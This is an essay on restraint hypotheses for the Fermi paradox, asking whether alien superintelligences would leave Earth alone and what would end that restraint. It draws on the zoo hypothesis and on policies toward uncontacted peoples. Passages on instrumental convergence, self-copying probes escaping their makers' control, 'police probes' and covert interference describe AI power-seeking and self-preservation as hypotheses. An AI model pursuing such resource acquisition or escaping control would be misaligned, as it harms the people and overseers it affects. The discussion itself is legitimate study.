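# Would advanced AIs leave less advanced civilizations alone? Hypotheses of restraint and the conditions that would end it

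## What the hypotheses claim and why they were proposed

A restraint hypothesis is a claim that advanced AIs or civilizations elsewhere in the universe could interfere with less advanced ones but choose not to, at least for a time. Most versions include a release condition, an event or level of development that ends the restraint. The less advanced civilization might mature, become dangerous, or come close to building a powerful AI of its own, and the advanced one might then welcome, rescue or attack it. The best-known version dates from 1973, when the astronomer John Ball proposed that extraterrestrials know about Earth and leave it alone, much as people leave a nature reserve alone. Later versions replace Ball's extraterrestrials with superintelligences, which are artificial systems far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

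These proposals all try to explain why, if superintelligences can arise and some arose long before humans did, none has interfered with Earth. One possible explanation is that none exist. No one has observed an extraterrestrial AI, and searches of the sky have so far found no accepted trace of one, so every restraint hypothesis is conjecture. The hypotheses are still worth considering because of some arithmetic about time.

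### The Fermi paradox in numbers

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" The Fermi paradox, which took its present shape in the 1970s, is the tension between the reasons to expect many old civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) explains why we might expect them. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history, so life ought to be common. Technology took about four billion years to follow, which might suggest that it is rare, but the Galaxy is old enough to allow for processes that slow.

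*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) gives the Milky Way an age of more than 13 billion years and a diameter of 100,000 light years. Earth is 4.54 billion years old. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), by Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, combined models of galaxy formation with a model of where rocky planets form, and found that such planets around Sun-like stars are on average 7 ± 1 billion years old. Subtracting Earth's age gives the figure Crawford uses: if civilizations are common and take about as long to appear as ours did, they have an average head start of about 2.5 billion years. Lineweaver's earlier paper, *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, gave a lower figure of 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years and estimated that about three quarters of Earth-like planets are older than Earth. Both results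 are averages for planets across the universe, not for the Milky Way or for civilizations, so 2.5 billion years is a rough figure that depends heavily on the assumptions about civilizations.

Crossing the Galaxy takes far less time. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip from edge to edge would take about a million years. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart estimated 650,000 years, or at most 2 million if the travellers pause at each star, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* reports that the physicist Frank Tipler estimated 4 million to 300 million years for machines that copy themselves as they go.

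The motion of stars sets a rough upper limit on how long it would take to cross the Galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) simulated settlement among drifting stars. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres a second and would carry their settlements across the Galaxy in 300 million years, however slow or short-ranged the ships are. Filling in the rest of the Galaxy would also be quick, since one settled system becomes 100 billion in about 36 doublings. A head start of 2.5 billion years would allow eight crossings at 300 million years each, or nearly four thousand at Hart's speed.

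William Newman and Carl Sagan disputed such numbers in 1981, arguing that a long-lived civilization must have low population growth, and that at low growth settling the Galaxy could take as long as the Galaxy's age or longer. Their argument assumes that crowding is the motive for travel, which is strange even for humans and more so for machines.

Considering other galaxies makes the problem harder. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a deliberately simple model with three quantities: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading technology, how fast the technology travels, and when the launches begin. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the technology spreads at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough.

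The absence of alien signals and the absence of alien visitors get mixed up in discussions of the Fermi paradox, but only the second is hard to explain. The absence of signals may be no puzzle. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) modelled life on each planet as a chain of random steps and computed the chance that a signal would have reached Earth during the 65 or so years in which anyone here could have noticed it. Across a wide range of assumptions the median chance was under 0.42, and it fell below 0.06 where planets typically need 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. The model doesn't include interstellar travel, so it doesn't explain the absence of visitors, which Hart called "Fact A". That absence is harder to explain because a visit could have happened at any time in the past few billion years, not just the last 65. As Crawford points out, had anyone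 taken Earth over for their own purposes, humans would not be here with their evolutionary history intact.

A selection effect may weaken that last point, because people can only find themselves on a planet that nobody has used up. Kipping grants that if we reason as a random draw from the observers who exist, an untouched Earth is very weak evidence about how full the rest of the universe is, since we might live in one of the remaining gaps. A rival rule gives more weight to universes that contain more observers, and under that rule his rough calculation favours a universe about 63 per cent full. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. However, this effect applies only to visitors who destroy what they find. Earth's people could exist alongside visitors who came, left a machine on the Moon and went home, and nobody has found such a machine.

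Restraint is one of several kinds of explanation for why we have not seen extraterrestrials. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) groups the main explanations into three: intelligence is rare, expansion is difficult, or extraterrestrials are already widespread but we cannot see them. Crawford thinks that either the zoo hypothesis is true or almost no one else is out there, and leans towards the latter.

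### What artificial intelligence adds

Hart had in mind settlers who would grow old on the way and need somewhere to live on arrival. These limits once gave some of the easiest answers to Fermi's question. A machine can switch itself off for the journey, carries no passengers, and can make do with an asteroid. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that large regions can stay empty when good planets are scarce, but Kipping notes that this scarcity matters much less to machines that need only raw material.

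In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how small such a machine might be. They settled on a self-copying device that weighs 30 grams, including its AI, and is carried by a larger rocket that slows it down at its destination. Collectors around the Sun would need about six hours of its output to launch these probes towards every galaxy they could ever reach. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the design. They also found more than 2.5 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now.

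In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in Scientific American, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that a biological species with technology may have only a few centuries or millennia before machines overtake it, while the machines could go on for billions of years. If so, anything old enough to have reached Earth is probably artificial. They add that such minds may be quiet and contemplative, since natural selection no longer shapes them. That inference seems too quick, because selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, and the machines that make more copies become more numerous. Rees and Livio also conclude that humans will be unable to fathom the machines' motives, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the machines may be contemplative.

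The most important difference for restraint is that an AI might hold a fixed goal, while no government can bind its descendants for a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a single decision-maker could program a whole fleet of probes, and that the programming might never change. Their probes would also go almost directly to their targets, with perhaps only two rounds of copying between the home world and its furthest outpost, so values would have little chance to drift. Others are less sure that the probes would stay under control. Tipler himself worried that a program clever enough to run such a probe might "go into business for itself", and Centauri Dreams raises the possibility that copying errors accumulating over aeons could turn some scouts into destroyers.

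AI makes it harder to explain why nobody has come, but easier to explain how a rule of leaving others alone, once adopted, could stay in force for a very long time. It may also weaken extinction as an explanation, because a civilization that dies out might leave its machines running. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) restates Fermi's question as why we see no machines or AIs colonizing the galaxy, and answers that machines will never be conscious and will stop working when their last owners die. This answer is weak because a probe doesn't need to be conscious to follow instructions to copy itself.

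### Why restraint needs a reason

Two claims from the philosophy of AI give reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be wise enough to leave weaker civilizations in peace.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could understand ethics better than any human and care only about the number of telescopes in existence. If the thesis is true, nobody can infer kindness or restraint from intelligence alone. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so evolved intelligence always comes with values built in. This may well be true of organisms, but it is less clear that it applies to a designed system. Values that serve an organism's survival also need not include any concern for strangers on another planet.

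Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) lists resource acquisition, self-preservation and self-improvement. An AI would want metal and energy whether its goal was to build telescopes, prove theorems or protect its makers. Earth is rich in metal and close to the Sun, a source of energy. Together, the two claims lead to the default expectation that an AI will take what it can reach, so its restraint needs an explanation.

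Two papers question how strong that default is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of the claim and argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the usual predictions of catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The first superintelligence in an otherwise empty galaxy would be about as close to absolute power as anything could be, so the default is probably strongest in the case that restraint hypotheses describe.

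### Four kinds of absence

From Earth, several quite different policies would look the same.

Non-interference means not altering another civilization's development. In 1983, for example, Sagan and Newman suggested that travellers might have bypassed the Solar System on purpose because intelligence was evolving here.

Non-contact is a weaker restraint than non-interference. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit unnoticed among the stars and act only to stop others from spreading. If such probes quietly disabled the first human starship, they would have interfered a great deal without making contact. Contact without interference is hardly ever possible, since a message from another world would change the world that received it.

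*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that exponential growth is unsustainable, so the civilizations that last are the ones that grow slowly. This non-expansion hypothesis doesn't assume any consideration for others, so a civilization might never come near Earth even if it were willing to interfere here.

Hiding concerns only what others can see, so an AI could expand everywhere and still hide. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could gather enough energy from small collectors in perhaps a dozen star systems to reach every star in the Galaxy discreetly. Evidence for one of these policies is therefore not evidence for the rest, and only non-interference would ensure that Earth's people continue to shape their own history.

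### What a restraint hypothesis has to explain

A hypothesis of this kind must explain why the AI holds back, what ends the restraint, and what stops a defector.

A motive for restraint, such as a liking for solitude, has to outweigh some good reasons to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that even a civilization with no use for the universe might occupy it, as insurance against disaster or to keep a rival from taking it first.

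The release condition determines what restraint would mean for a precursor civilization, a biological one that has not yet built a superintelligence but might. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* mentions that observers may be waiting for human society to become sophisticated enough, for instance by starting to send deliberate messages to the stars. A vague condition such as "when they are ready" is much less useful because it could never turn out to be wrong, whereas people could send messages, hear nothing and conclude that the specific condition was wrong.

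Most versions are vulnerable to defection. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) observes that a single civilization breaking the treaty is enough to end Earth's isolation. A smaller group might be enough too. Armstrong and Sandberg list religious groups, fugitives and space travel enthusiasts among those who might leave without permission. Kipping's model suggests that even one runaway launch per million galaxies, spreading at a tenth of light speed, would have filled half the universe. Restraint on that scale requires either that practically everyone able to interfere is inclined not to, or that one power arrived early enough to police the others, in which case only that power's motives matter.

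## Earth as a reserve until humanity matures: the zoo hypothesis

### Ball's argument

John Ball's short paper *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but is deliberately staying silent. Most people who searched for extraterrestrials in the early 1970s assumed that someone was trying to talk to us, which Ball thought unlikely.

Ball started from premises that the searchers already accepted. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, these were that life arises wherever conditions suit it and that the universe has many such places. He then argued that human technology is so young that few other civilizations are likely to be at the same stage now. His later essay *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, revised in 2004, estimates that if about 100 stars form in the Galaxy each year, only about one star in ten million is within a thousand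 years of the Sun's age. If every civilization takes as long to develop as ours did, nearly all the others would be far behind us or far ahead.

Judging by what has happened on Earth, Ball thought most civilizations with inferior technology would end up "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated" (quoted in Felton 2022, *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). The most advanced civilizations would then be in control, so only their wishes would matter. Since humans haven't noticed any of them, Ball concluded that they must be avoiding us on purpose. He found a precedent in the wilderness areas that people set aside on Earth. In a perfect zoo, he wrote, the animals "do not interact with, and are unaware of, their zookeepers".

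Ball draws two conflicting lessons from human history, that strong civilizations take over weak ones and that they sometimes set aside something weaker and leave it in peace. The astronomer Frank Drake saw no support in human history for an ethic of non-interference, and no evidence that humans would follow one if they were colonizing the stars. Ball could point to nature reserves, but people have often created them after taking much of the surrounding land, so the comparison suggests a galaxy that is mostly built up, with a few wild patches. His hypothesis therefore depends on the keepers being able to hide the built-up part from us, which he assumes they can do.

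The same paper mentions a variant that Ball found "morbid and grotesque", the laboratory hypothesis, in which Earth is the keepers' experiment. Ball put this outside science because it makes no predictions and casts doubt on its own premises. The earlier version of his essay, Ball (1985), explains that if extraterrestrials dabble in human affairs, nobody can trust the results of human experiments and observations.

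That version also sorts the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories, from an empty universe to an all-powerful god. The sixth and seventh are forms of the zoo hypothesis. In the fifth, extraterrestrials know about Earth and ignore it, which Ball considered a likely answer that people dislike because it hurts their pride. By 2004 he leaned towards the sixth, in which a few alien scientists study Earth and the rest of their kind have never heard of it. He compared these scientists to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who knew and cared about army ants when Bill Clinton didn't. Earth would have much less protection in this case than in a reserve with wardens, because a few scientists might be overruled if others wanted the planet.

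In Ball's original hypothesis, a perfect zoo is permanent. It has no condition for release, and he predicted that humans would never find the keepers. His 2004 essay suggests why extraterrestrials are unlikely to be waiting for humans to mature enough to join their society. Based on the time scales involved, Ball compares how a typical extraterrestrial would see humans to how humans see oysters or trilobites.

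### Waiting for humanity to be ready

The idea of a temporary reserve is older than Ball's permanent one. In an unpublished 1933 manuscript, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that beings from other worlds had not visited because humanity was not yet ready for them.

The mathematician I. J. Good (1980) supposes in *The Chief Entities*, a revision of a 1969 essay, that old civilizations build "ultraintelligent" machines, his term for superintelligences. He suggests that these machines, or hybrids of machines and organisms, now belong to a stable and peaceful galactic community. He takes the fact that nobody has annihilated us yet as strong evidence of this peace, though an empty galaxy would explain it equally well.

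Good suggests, apparently half in jest, that the Chief Entities keep quiet because Earth is useful material for doctoral theses and intervening "would bias their statistics". His kinder reason is that news of their existence might take away a primitive culture's motives for working and lead to chaos. In his account, the wait ends soon after humans build an ultraintelligent machine, since we would otherwise be "liable to become obstreperous". He wrongly expected humans to build one before the end of the twentieth century. He adds that if the Chief Entities are themselves machines, they might be waiting for machines to take over here.

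Several related ideas date from the decade after Ball's paper. In 1975 David Viewing stated the underlying puzzle in a form that later writers took up: all our reasoning implies that others must exist, yet we do not see them. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell imagined a Galactic Club, a community of civilizations that younger ones might eventually join. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, suspect that deliberate concealment is popular in science fiction partly because of the hope of joining. A club would give its members a reason to care when a newcomer is ready, but they would all have to keep the same rule across thousands of light years, which is a separate difficulty.

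David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, noted in *The Great Silence* (1983) that machines might spread through the Galaxy in place of their makers. In a 2013 comment on Centauri Dreams, he described the motives for silence in his catalogue as ranging from "cowering dread" to a benevolent wish to let Earth's culture grow. In his benevolent version, which Science Frontiers quotes, one long-lived culture might have happened to respect life's hidden potential and passed the habit on to later space-faring species. This version doesn't assume that older species are wiser. The sky might be silent for the same reason that adults speak softly in a nursery.

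Brin's version of the zoo hypothesis assumes less than most. One decent species near the beginning would be enough to start a tradition of restraint, so he doesn't have to assume that intelligence always brings kindness. But the tradition would have to survive among species that never chose it, perhaps long after its founders were gone.

### What an undisturbed civilization is worth

Kindness is an unreliable motive for restraint, because the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it from a superintelligence. The fullest argument for waiting appeals to self-interest instead. In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, Kuiper and Morris (1977) first argue that because the Galaxy can be crossed in a short time, it is either nearly empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. If it is colonized, we can reasonably ask what the colonizers might want from us.

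Kuiper and Morris argue that an older civilization would want knowledge from us. It can find metal and sunlight in countless places, but it can't easily get the ideas of people who have never heard of it. A civilization left alone starts from its own biology and history, makes its own mistakes, and may discover something the older one missed. Contact at the wrong moment would end this independent development. In a sentence that Ball quotes, Kuiper and Morris warn that complete contact, with the superior civilization's whole store of knowledge open to us, "would abort [our] further development". Humans would then mostly learn what the visitors already knew, and the visitors would lose a source of new knowledge.

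Ball thought the same point gave humans a reason to be glad of the silence, since he would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil". The cosmologist John Barrow had a similar worry. Centauri Dreams quotes him comparing a civilization that gets its science from extraterrestrials to a child who receives "a collection of completed crossword puzzles". But these losses would be ours, so they give watchers a reason to stay silent only if the watchers care about humans. They also have to be weighed against the harm silence does, because someone dying of a disease the watchers could cure might gladly give up the joy of discovery. The novelist James Cambias thinks rules against interference combine "outrageous arrogance" with "overblown self-loathing", as reported in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024).

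In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart extended the argument from one planet to the whole population of civilizations. Messages over interstellar distances are practically one-way because any reply comes too late to shape the conversation. Civilizations that receive them take on the sender's ideas, while the sender learns little in return. The civilizations become more alike, leaving less variety for everyone to learn from. Smart expects advanced civilizations to see this and adopt a rule against broadcasting. The astronomer Fred Hoyle also valued this variety in *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe*. He thought that if interstellar travel were feasible, the first species to manage it would probably leave the Galaxy with only one form of intelligent creature, "a loss of richness". Hoyle relied on distance to prevent that, but a superintelligence with self-copying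 probes would have overcome that obstacle.

The information argument has several gaps. Kuiper and Morris describe complete contact, but a watcher could greet humanity without sharing its knowledge. A greeting would still change human thought, though probably much less than sharing that knowledge would. The watcher is also likely to know much of what humans discover already, because physics and mathematics are the same everywhere. Original human contributions seem more likely in art, institutions and unusual perspectives, and some AIs would have no use for those.

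Curiosity might even be a reason to interfere. Anyone who wants to know what makes civilizations succeed or fail could learn more by changing one thing and seeing what happens than by watching a single undisturbed history. Curiosity therefore supports Ball's laboratory as well as his zoo. A careful experimenter would still leave some planets alone as a control group, as happens to Earth in Iain M. Banks's story *The State of the Art*, but only for as long as the experiment needed them.

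The value of one more civilization also depends on how many the watcher has already seen. If it wants to estimate an average, such as how long young civilizations last, the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Going from one case to four would halve the error, but going from 10,000 to 10,001 would reduce it by only about 0.005 per cent. Ball assumes that life is nearly everywhere, and Good assumes that his Chief Entities have vast experience of emerging civilizations. If so, another example would add little information unless it were very unusual. The information argument is therefore strongest if civilizations are rare, which fits badly with Ball's crowded galaxy.

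### What could end the wait

Writers have proposed many release conditions, most with little explanation. A workable condition has to be detectable by the watchers and should matter to them.

Interstellar travel is probably the most familiar threshold. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu mention the discovery of light-speed travel, and in *Star Trek* the threshold is a ship that travels faster than light. Watchers would almost certainly notice a starship, and they would have good reason to care, because its crew could reach their homes, compete with them for planets or run into them. Slower craft don't seem to count. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen 2015) describes an imaginary visitor to the present-day Solar System who finds two working human spacecraft already in interstellar space, though at their speed they would need tens of thousands of years to reach another star. If the threshold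 is a tenth of light speed, humans might cross it within a few centuries, according to Kuiper and Morris.

Ethical or political standards are harder to detect. For example, the watchers might wait until humans stop trying to destroy one another, or until humans can handle advanced technology wisely. The second condition comes from a version of the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule of non-interference, that Michaud (2015) describes. The watchers would have reason to care about such standards because people who settle their quarrels peacefully make safer neighbours and safer recipients of powerful tools.

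Observers could see some evidence of how mature humanity is. Nielsen's visitor infers from the planet's energy use, transport networks and neglected dangers that the civilization covers the whole Earth but can't coordinate action on that scale. Humanity's values would be harder to observe. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* cites estimates that a distant listener could detect Earth's radio and television leakage from about 25 to 100 light years away. Some researchers think this would take enormous antennas, though, and a detectable signal might still be too faint to decipher. The same paper points out that people often regard even recent societies as primitive, so a more advanced species might find any human society unfit for contact.

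Unlike most other conditions, a test of character provides a good reason for secrecy, because people who knew that good behaviour would get them into a Galactic Club might behave well only until they were admitted.

The discovery of a probe is much easier to detect, because the probe itself can register it. In Arthur C. Clarke's story *The Sentinel* (1951), a beacon on the Moon reacts when humans discover it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu mention a variant in which humans have to start a conversation with a nearby intelligent probe. The watchers could live far away and wouldn't have to judge whether humanity is wise. But finding an object on the Moon shows little more than an ability to reach the Moon, so this condition makes sense mainly as an easily checked stand-in for another. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* recommends a deliberate invitation over ordinary radio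 and television, which would at least show the watchers that someone wants to talk. It is less clear why that should outweigh their reasons for silence, since a young civilization could want contact and still be ruined by it.

Of the conditions that might end the reserve, humans building a powerful AI would matter most to the watchers. Good worried about obstreperous humans as new rivals, since he expected an intelligence explosion to make human technology unrecognizable within a thousand years. This condition also fits Ball's comparison of humans to oysters better than the others do. If the watchers are hundreds of millions of years ahead, peace treaties and slow starships would barely change how humans look to them, but a machine that redesigns itself might quickly close much of the gap.

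This may also be the hardest condition to check from far away. Nielsen's visitor finds large mainframe computers in 1962 and computers in every part of life fifty years later. Someone in orbit could see the buildings and the electricity they use, but would need access to the data inside to know what the machines can do. Watchers 100 light years away would learn of a new AI a century late, and their response would take at least another century to arrive. Anyone using this condition would therefore want a probe in the Solar System with the authority to act alone. Good foresaw part of this problem and gave his galactic government a fixed constitution, with copies spread widely, because thousands of years is too long to wait for instructions.

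### When waiting stops paying

Most of these conditions describe some kind of progress. A simple calculation, using invented numbers for illustration, suggests that the wait could end for a less flattering reason.

Suppose that a watcher gains information worth *v* from each year it observes an undisturbed civilization, and that contact would end this gain. Suppose also that the civilization has a yearly probability *h* of destroying itself, which would deprive the watcher of a future partner worth *V*, and that contact would remove this danger. Waiting another year then gains *v* but carries an expected loss of *hV*, so the watcher should wait only while *hV* is less than *v*. If *v* is 1 and *V* is 1,000, the watcher should make contact once the yearly risk of self-destruction passes 0.1 per cent, which is equivalent to a risk of nearly 10 per cent over a century.

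Only the ratio of *V* to *v* matters, so *V* can be measured in years of observation. A watcher that hoped to exchange ideas with humans for a million years might set the ratio at a million. It would then step in once the yearly risk reached one in a million, and hardly any young civilization would be safe enough to leave alone.

Maturity still affects the calculation. Kuiper and Morris object to contact early enough to stop people from thinking for themselves. Once a civilization can meet an older one and remain creative, the watcher loses little by making contact, so *v* falls towards zero and even a slight danger is reason enough to call. But a dangerous civilization can reach the threshold without maturing. And if maturity mainly makes a civilization safer and leaves *v* unchanged, it is a reason to keep waiting. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* appeals to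 danger in its proposed invitation, which would tell any listeners that humanity can destroy itself and may need help to survive.

Nielsen's other thought experiment imagines that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became a nuclear war that ended civilization. Suppose a watcher had put the chance of that outcome at one in ten and stayed away regardless. Waiting would have been the better choice only if *V* were less than ten times *v*, which means that the watcher valued humanity's entire future at less than ten years of notes. Or perhaps the watcher stayed away because it could predict that the crisis would pass. Good expects his Chief Entities to have excellent judgment of that kind. If watchers could not predict this, the lack of any rescue in 1962 is some evidence against watchers who value us highly and would make contact to save us.

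The calculation leaves out two things. One is that contact might be deadly. If it has a one in two chance of destroying the civilization no matter when it happens, the expected value of a partner halves and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year. The resulting delay is limited, because waiting doesn't make contact any safer. If contact does become safer as a civilization matures, the case for waiting is much stronger.

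The other omission is secret help. A watcher able to cross the Galaxy could probably disable a few missiles without revealing itself. That would save the civilization and preserve most of the information, and humans would attribute their survival to luck. So danger may well lead a watcher to interfere without making contact, which would put Earth in Ball's eighth category, in which extraterrestrials occasionally dabble in our affairs.

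A new AI could change both sides of the calculation. It might raise the risk that its makers destroy themselves, and it might soon rediscover most of what the watchers know, leaving the watchers fewer original ideas to collect. It could also threaten the watchers directly, in which case *V* would have to include their losses. We can't tell from the calculation whether they would then arrive to welcome the AI, to rescue its makers or to destroy both.

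### Watching or simulating

The people who first made the information argument mostly imagined observers with telescopes and libraries. A superintelligence might also be able to study young civilizations by simulating them. It could run thousands of histories, repeat the interesting ones with small changes, and skip uneventful centuries. If this gave it the same information and used fewer resources than it gave up by leaving Earth alone, the argument for a reserve would fail.

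Hoyle gives a reason to doubt that Earth could be simulated perfectly. He says scientists can model limited parts of the world very well but fail when they try for full detail, and he doubts that there is "any simpler description of the universe than the universe itself". A perfect simulation of Earth might therefore need something about as complicated as Earth. The real Earth already exists, and to keep it the watcher only has to give up other uses of the planet and its sunlight.

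Hoyle's point is strong against a watcher that wants to know exactly what humans will do next. It is weaker against one interested in civilizations generally, which could simulate plausible ones without copying ours atom by atom. Those simulations would still need checking, because a mistaken assumption about how minds work would affect every run. Real civilizations can reveal mistakes that the simulations can't, so a superintelligence has a reason to keep some of them undisturbed, at least until its predictions stop failing.

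This case for restraint is much narrower than Kuiper and Morris's. It protects only the civilizations the watcher needs to check its models, and only while it needs them. The watcher might also record Earth in great detail, continue its history in a simulation and use the planet for something else. The simulation would gradually diverge from what would have happened on the real Earth, but a watcher that wanted a variety of ideas might not mind. Curiosity can therefore give a superintelligence a reason to preserve what humans know and might think of next without a reason to keep humans alive.

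## A human case: the policy of not contacting isolated peoples

Ball compared Earth to a wilderness area, but some later writers on the zoo hypothesis use a human comparison. James Felton's article *The Zoo Hypothesis*, for example, mentions the tribes that governments leave uncontacted. This comparison is more useful because people, unlike wildlife, can refuse contact or ask for it. Governments have also tried both contact and avoidance, so there is some evidence about how many people die under each policy.

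Isolated or uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups that avoid outsiders and have no lasting relations with them. They generally know that outsiders exist. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by Survival International, which campaigns for these groups, reports that most have metal tools they traded for, took or found.

### How Brazil stopped seeking contact

For much of the twentieth century, Brazil's government treated contact as a way to protect isolated peoples. Amorim describes some of the results in *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista*. In the early 1970s, the government planned a highway through the middle of the Panará people's land, and FUNAI, the national agency for Indigenous affairs, set out to contact them. The Panará population fell by two thirds, mostly from diseases caught through contact. The Tapayuna were down to 44 survivors by 1971,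 when the government moved them to a park, and large farms now occupy their former land.

*Uma análise sobre o colapso da política de não contato* (Lenarducci, 2020) reports that FUNAI reversed this policy in 1987 after a meeting of its field agents led by the explorer Sydney Possuelo. The agency's teams now look for camps, paths and leftover food, use them to map where a group lives, and try to have the land closed to outsiders. They first succeeded at Massaco, near the Bolivian border, where an unknown group was planting hundreds of spikes in the loggers' tracks. The team got the land reserved for that group alone and the invaders removed without meeting the group.

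The rule allows contact in some cases. FUNAI's *Sistema de Proteção ao Índio Isolado*, a presentation to Brazil's Senate from about 2014, lists three ways contact can begin. The isolated people may seek it, or their neighbours may. FUNAI may start it only if a group is in danger, the state can't remove the danger any other way, and the group needs the intervention to survive. Amorim gives an epidemic as an example.

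FUNAI waits for a request or an emergency before making contact, regardless of how developed the group is. Most of the conditions proposed for ending restraint toward Earth depend on human progress, so the human policy is a poor precedent for the idea that someone is waiting for humanity to mature.

### North Sentinel Island

India has a similar policy for North Sentinel, an island in the Indian Ocean about the size of Manhattan. Officials visited from time to time between the 1960s and the late 1990s, and the islanders sometimes accepted coconuts from them. In 1974 a visiting party left a doll and a pig on the shore. According to Survival International, the islanders speared both and shot a filmmaker in the thigh. India now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of the island.

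The islanders do much of the enforcement themselves. In 2006 they killed two men who had been fishing illegally nearby when their boat drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. Police arrested a would-be social media influencer who landed briefly in 2025.

### How well the policy holds

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Its estimate in 2000 was at least 70, and the increase comes largely from better records. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining more than 40 per cent, and drug gangs more than 30 per cent. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. The organisation warns that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years. This forecast comes from a campaign group and is hard to check, but plenty of evidence shows that outsiders are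 invading the groups' land. Grattan (2025), in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, reports that the Mashco Piro of Peru killed loggers who had entered their territory, and that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Ecuador had failed to protect two isolated peoples.

Brazil has often spent little on protecting its isolated groups. FUNAI asked for 13.3 million reais for this work in 2014 and got 2.8 million. In 2011, FUNAI closed a base on the Envira River, partly because drug traffickers kept invading it. Three years later, an isolated group from the area, the Txapanawa, made contact at a village downstream and showed officials their gunshot scars. Wallace (2015) reported in *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* that such encounters were pushing officials in Brazil and Peru to rethink their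 policies.

Governments can also weaken the rule themselves. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, an evangelical pastor ran the unit for isolated peoples and had access to their coordinates. In 2020 FUNAI issued an ordinance letting its regional offices authorise contact, which previously only the specialist unit could do, according to Instituto Socioambiental's *Em meio a crise do coronavírus, Funai edita portaria que ameaça isolados*.

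### How many people die after contact

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) has the best numbers on deaths from these epidemics. It covers 117 recorded epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics. On average, an epidemic killed 25 per cent of a society per year, and the worst killed 97 per cent. These societies are small and rarely encounter the diseases, so hardly anyone is immune. People of all ages fall ill together, and few are left to find food or look after children.

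Death rates have fallen over time. The statistical model gives 24 per cent a year for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one in 2015. These figures don't measure the risk of dying from contact, because the data include only epidemics. They leave out contacts that made nobody ill and groups that died out before anyone could record it. Only four epidemics in the data occurred after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, which typically kills few of the people it infects.

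Medical care seems to greatly reduce deaths after contact. In Paraguay, only one of 25 Northern Ache died after a 1978 contact in which missionaries and anthropologists provided antibiotics and food. None of the 35 people in another Ache group died when a missionary family moved in and stayed. In Peru, missionaries cared well for the Yora for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within weeks after the missionaries went on leave. These few cases, mostly from places where Hill worked, show that a safe contact is possible but not how often governments would manage one.

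Groups that survive contact usually recover. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied census records from Brazil's 238 contacted societies. The 24 societies with the most useful records lost an average of 43 per cent of their population after contact. Most surviving groups were growing again within a decade, often by 3 to 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, a group would make up a 43 per cent loss in about 14 years. However, epidemics tend to kill old people, and much of a group's knowledge is lost when they die. The sample also leaves out the roughly three quarters of Brazil's known Indigenous societies that had already died out.

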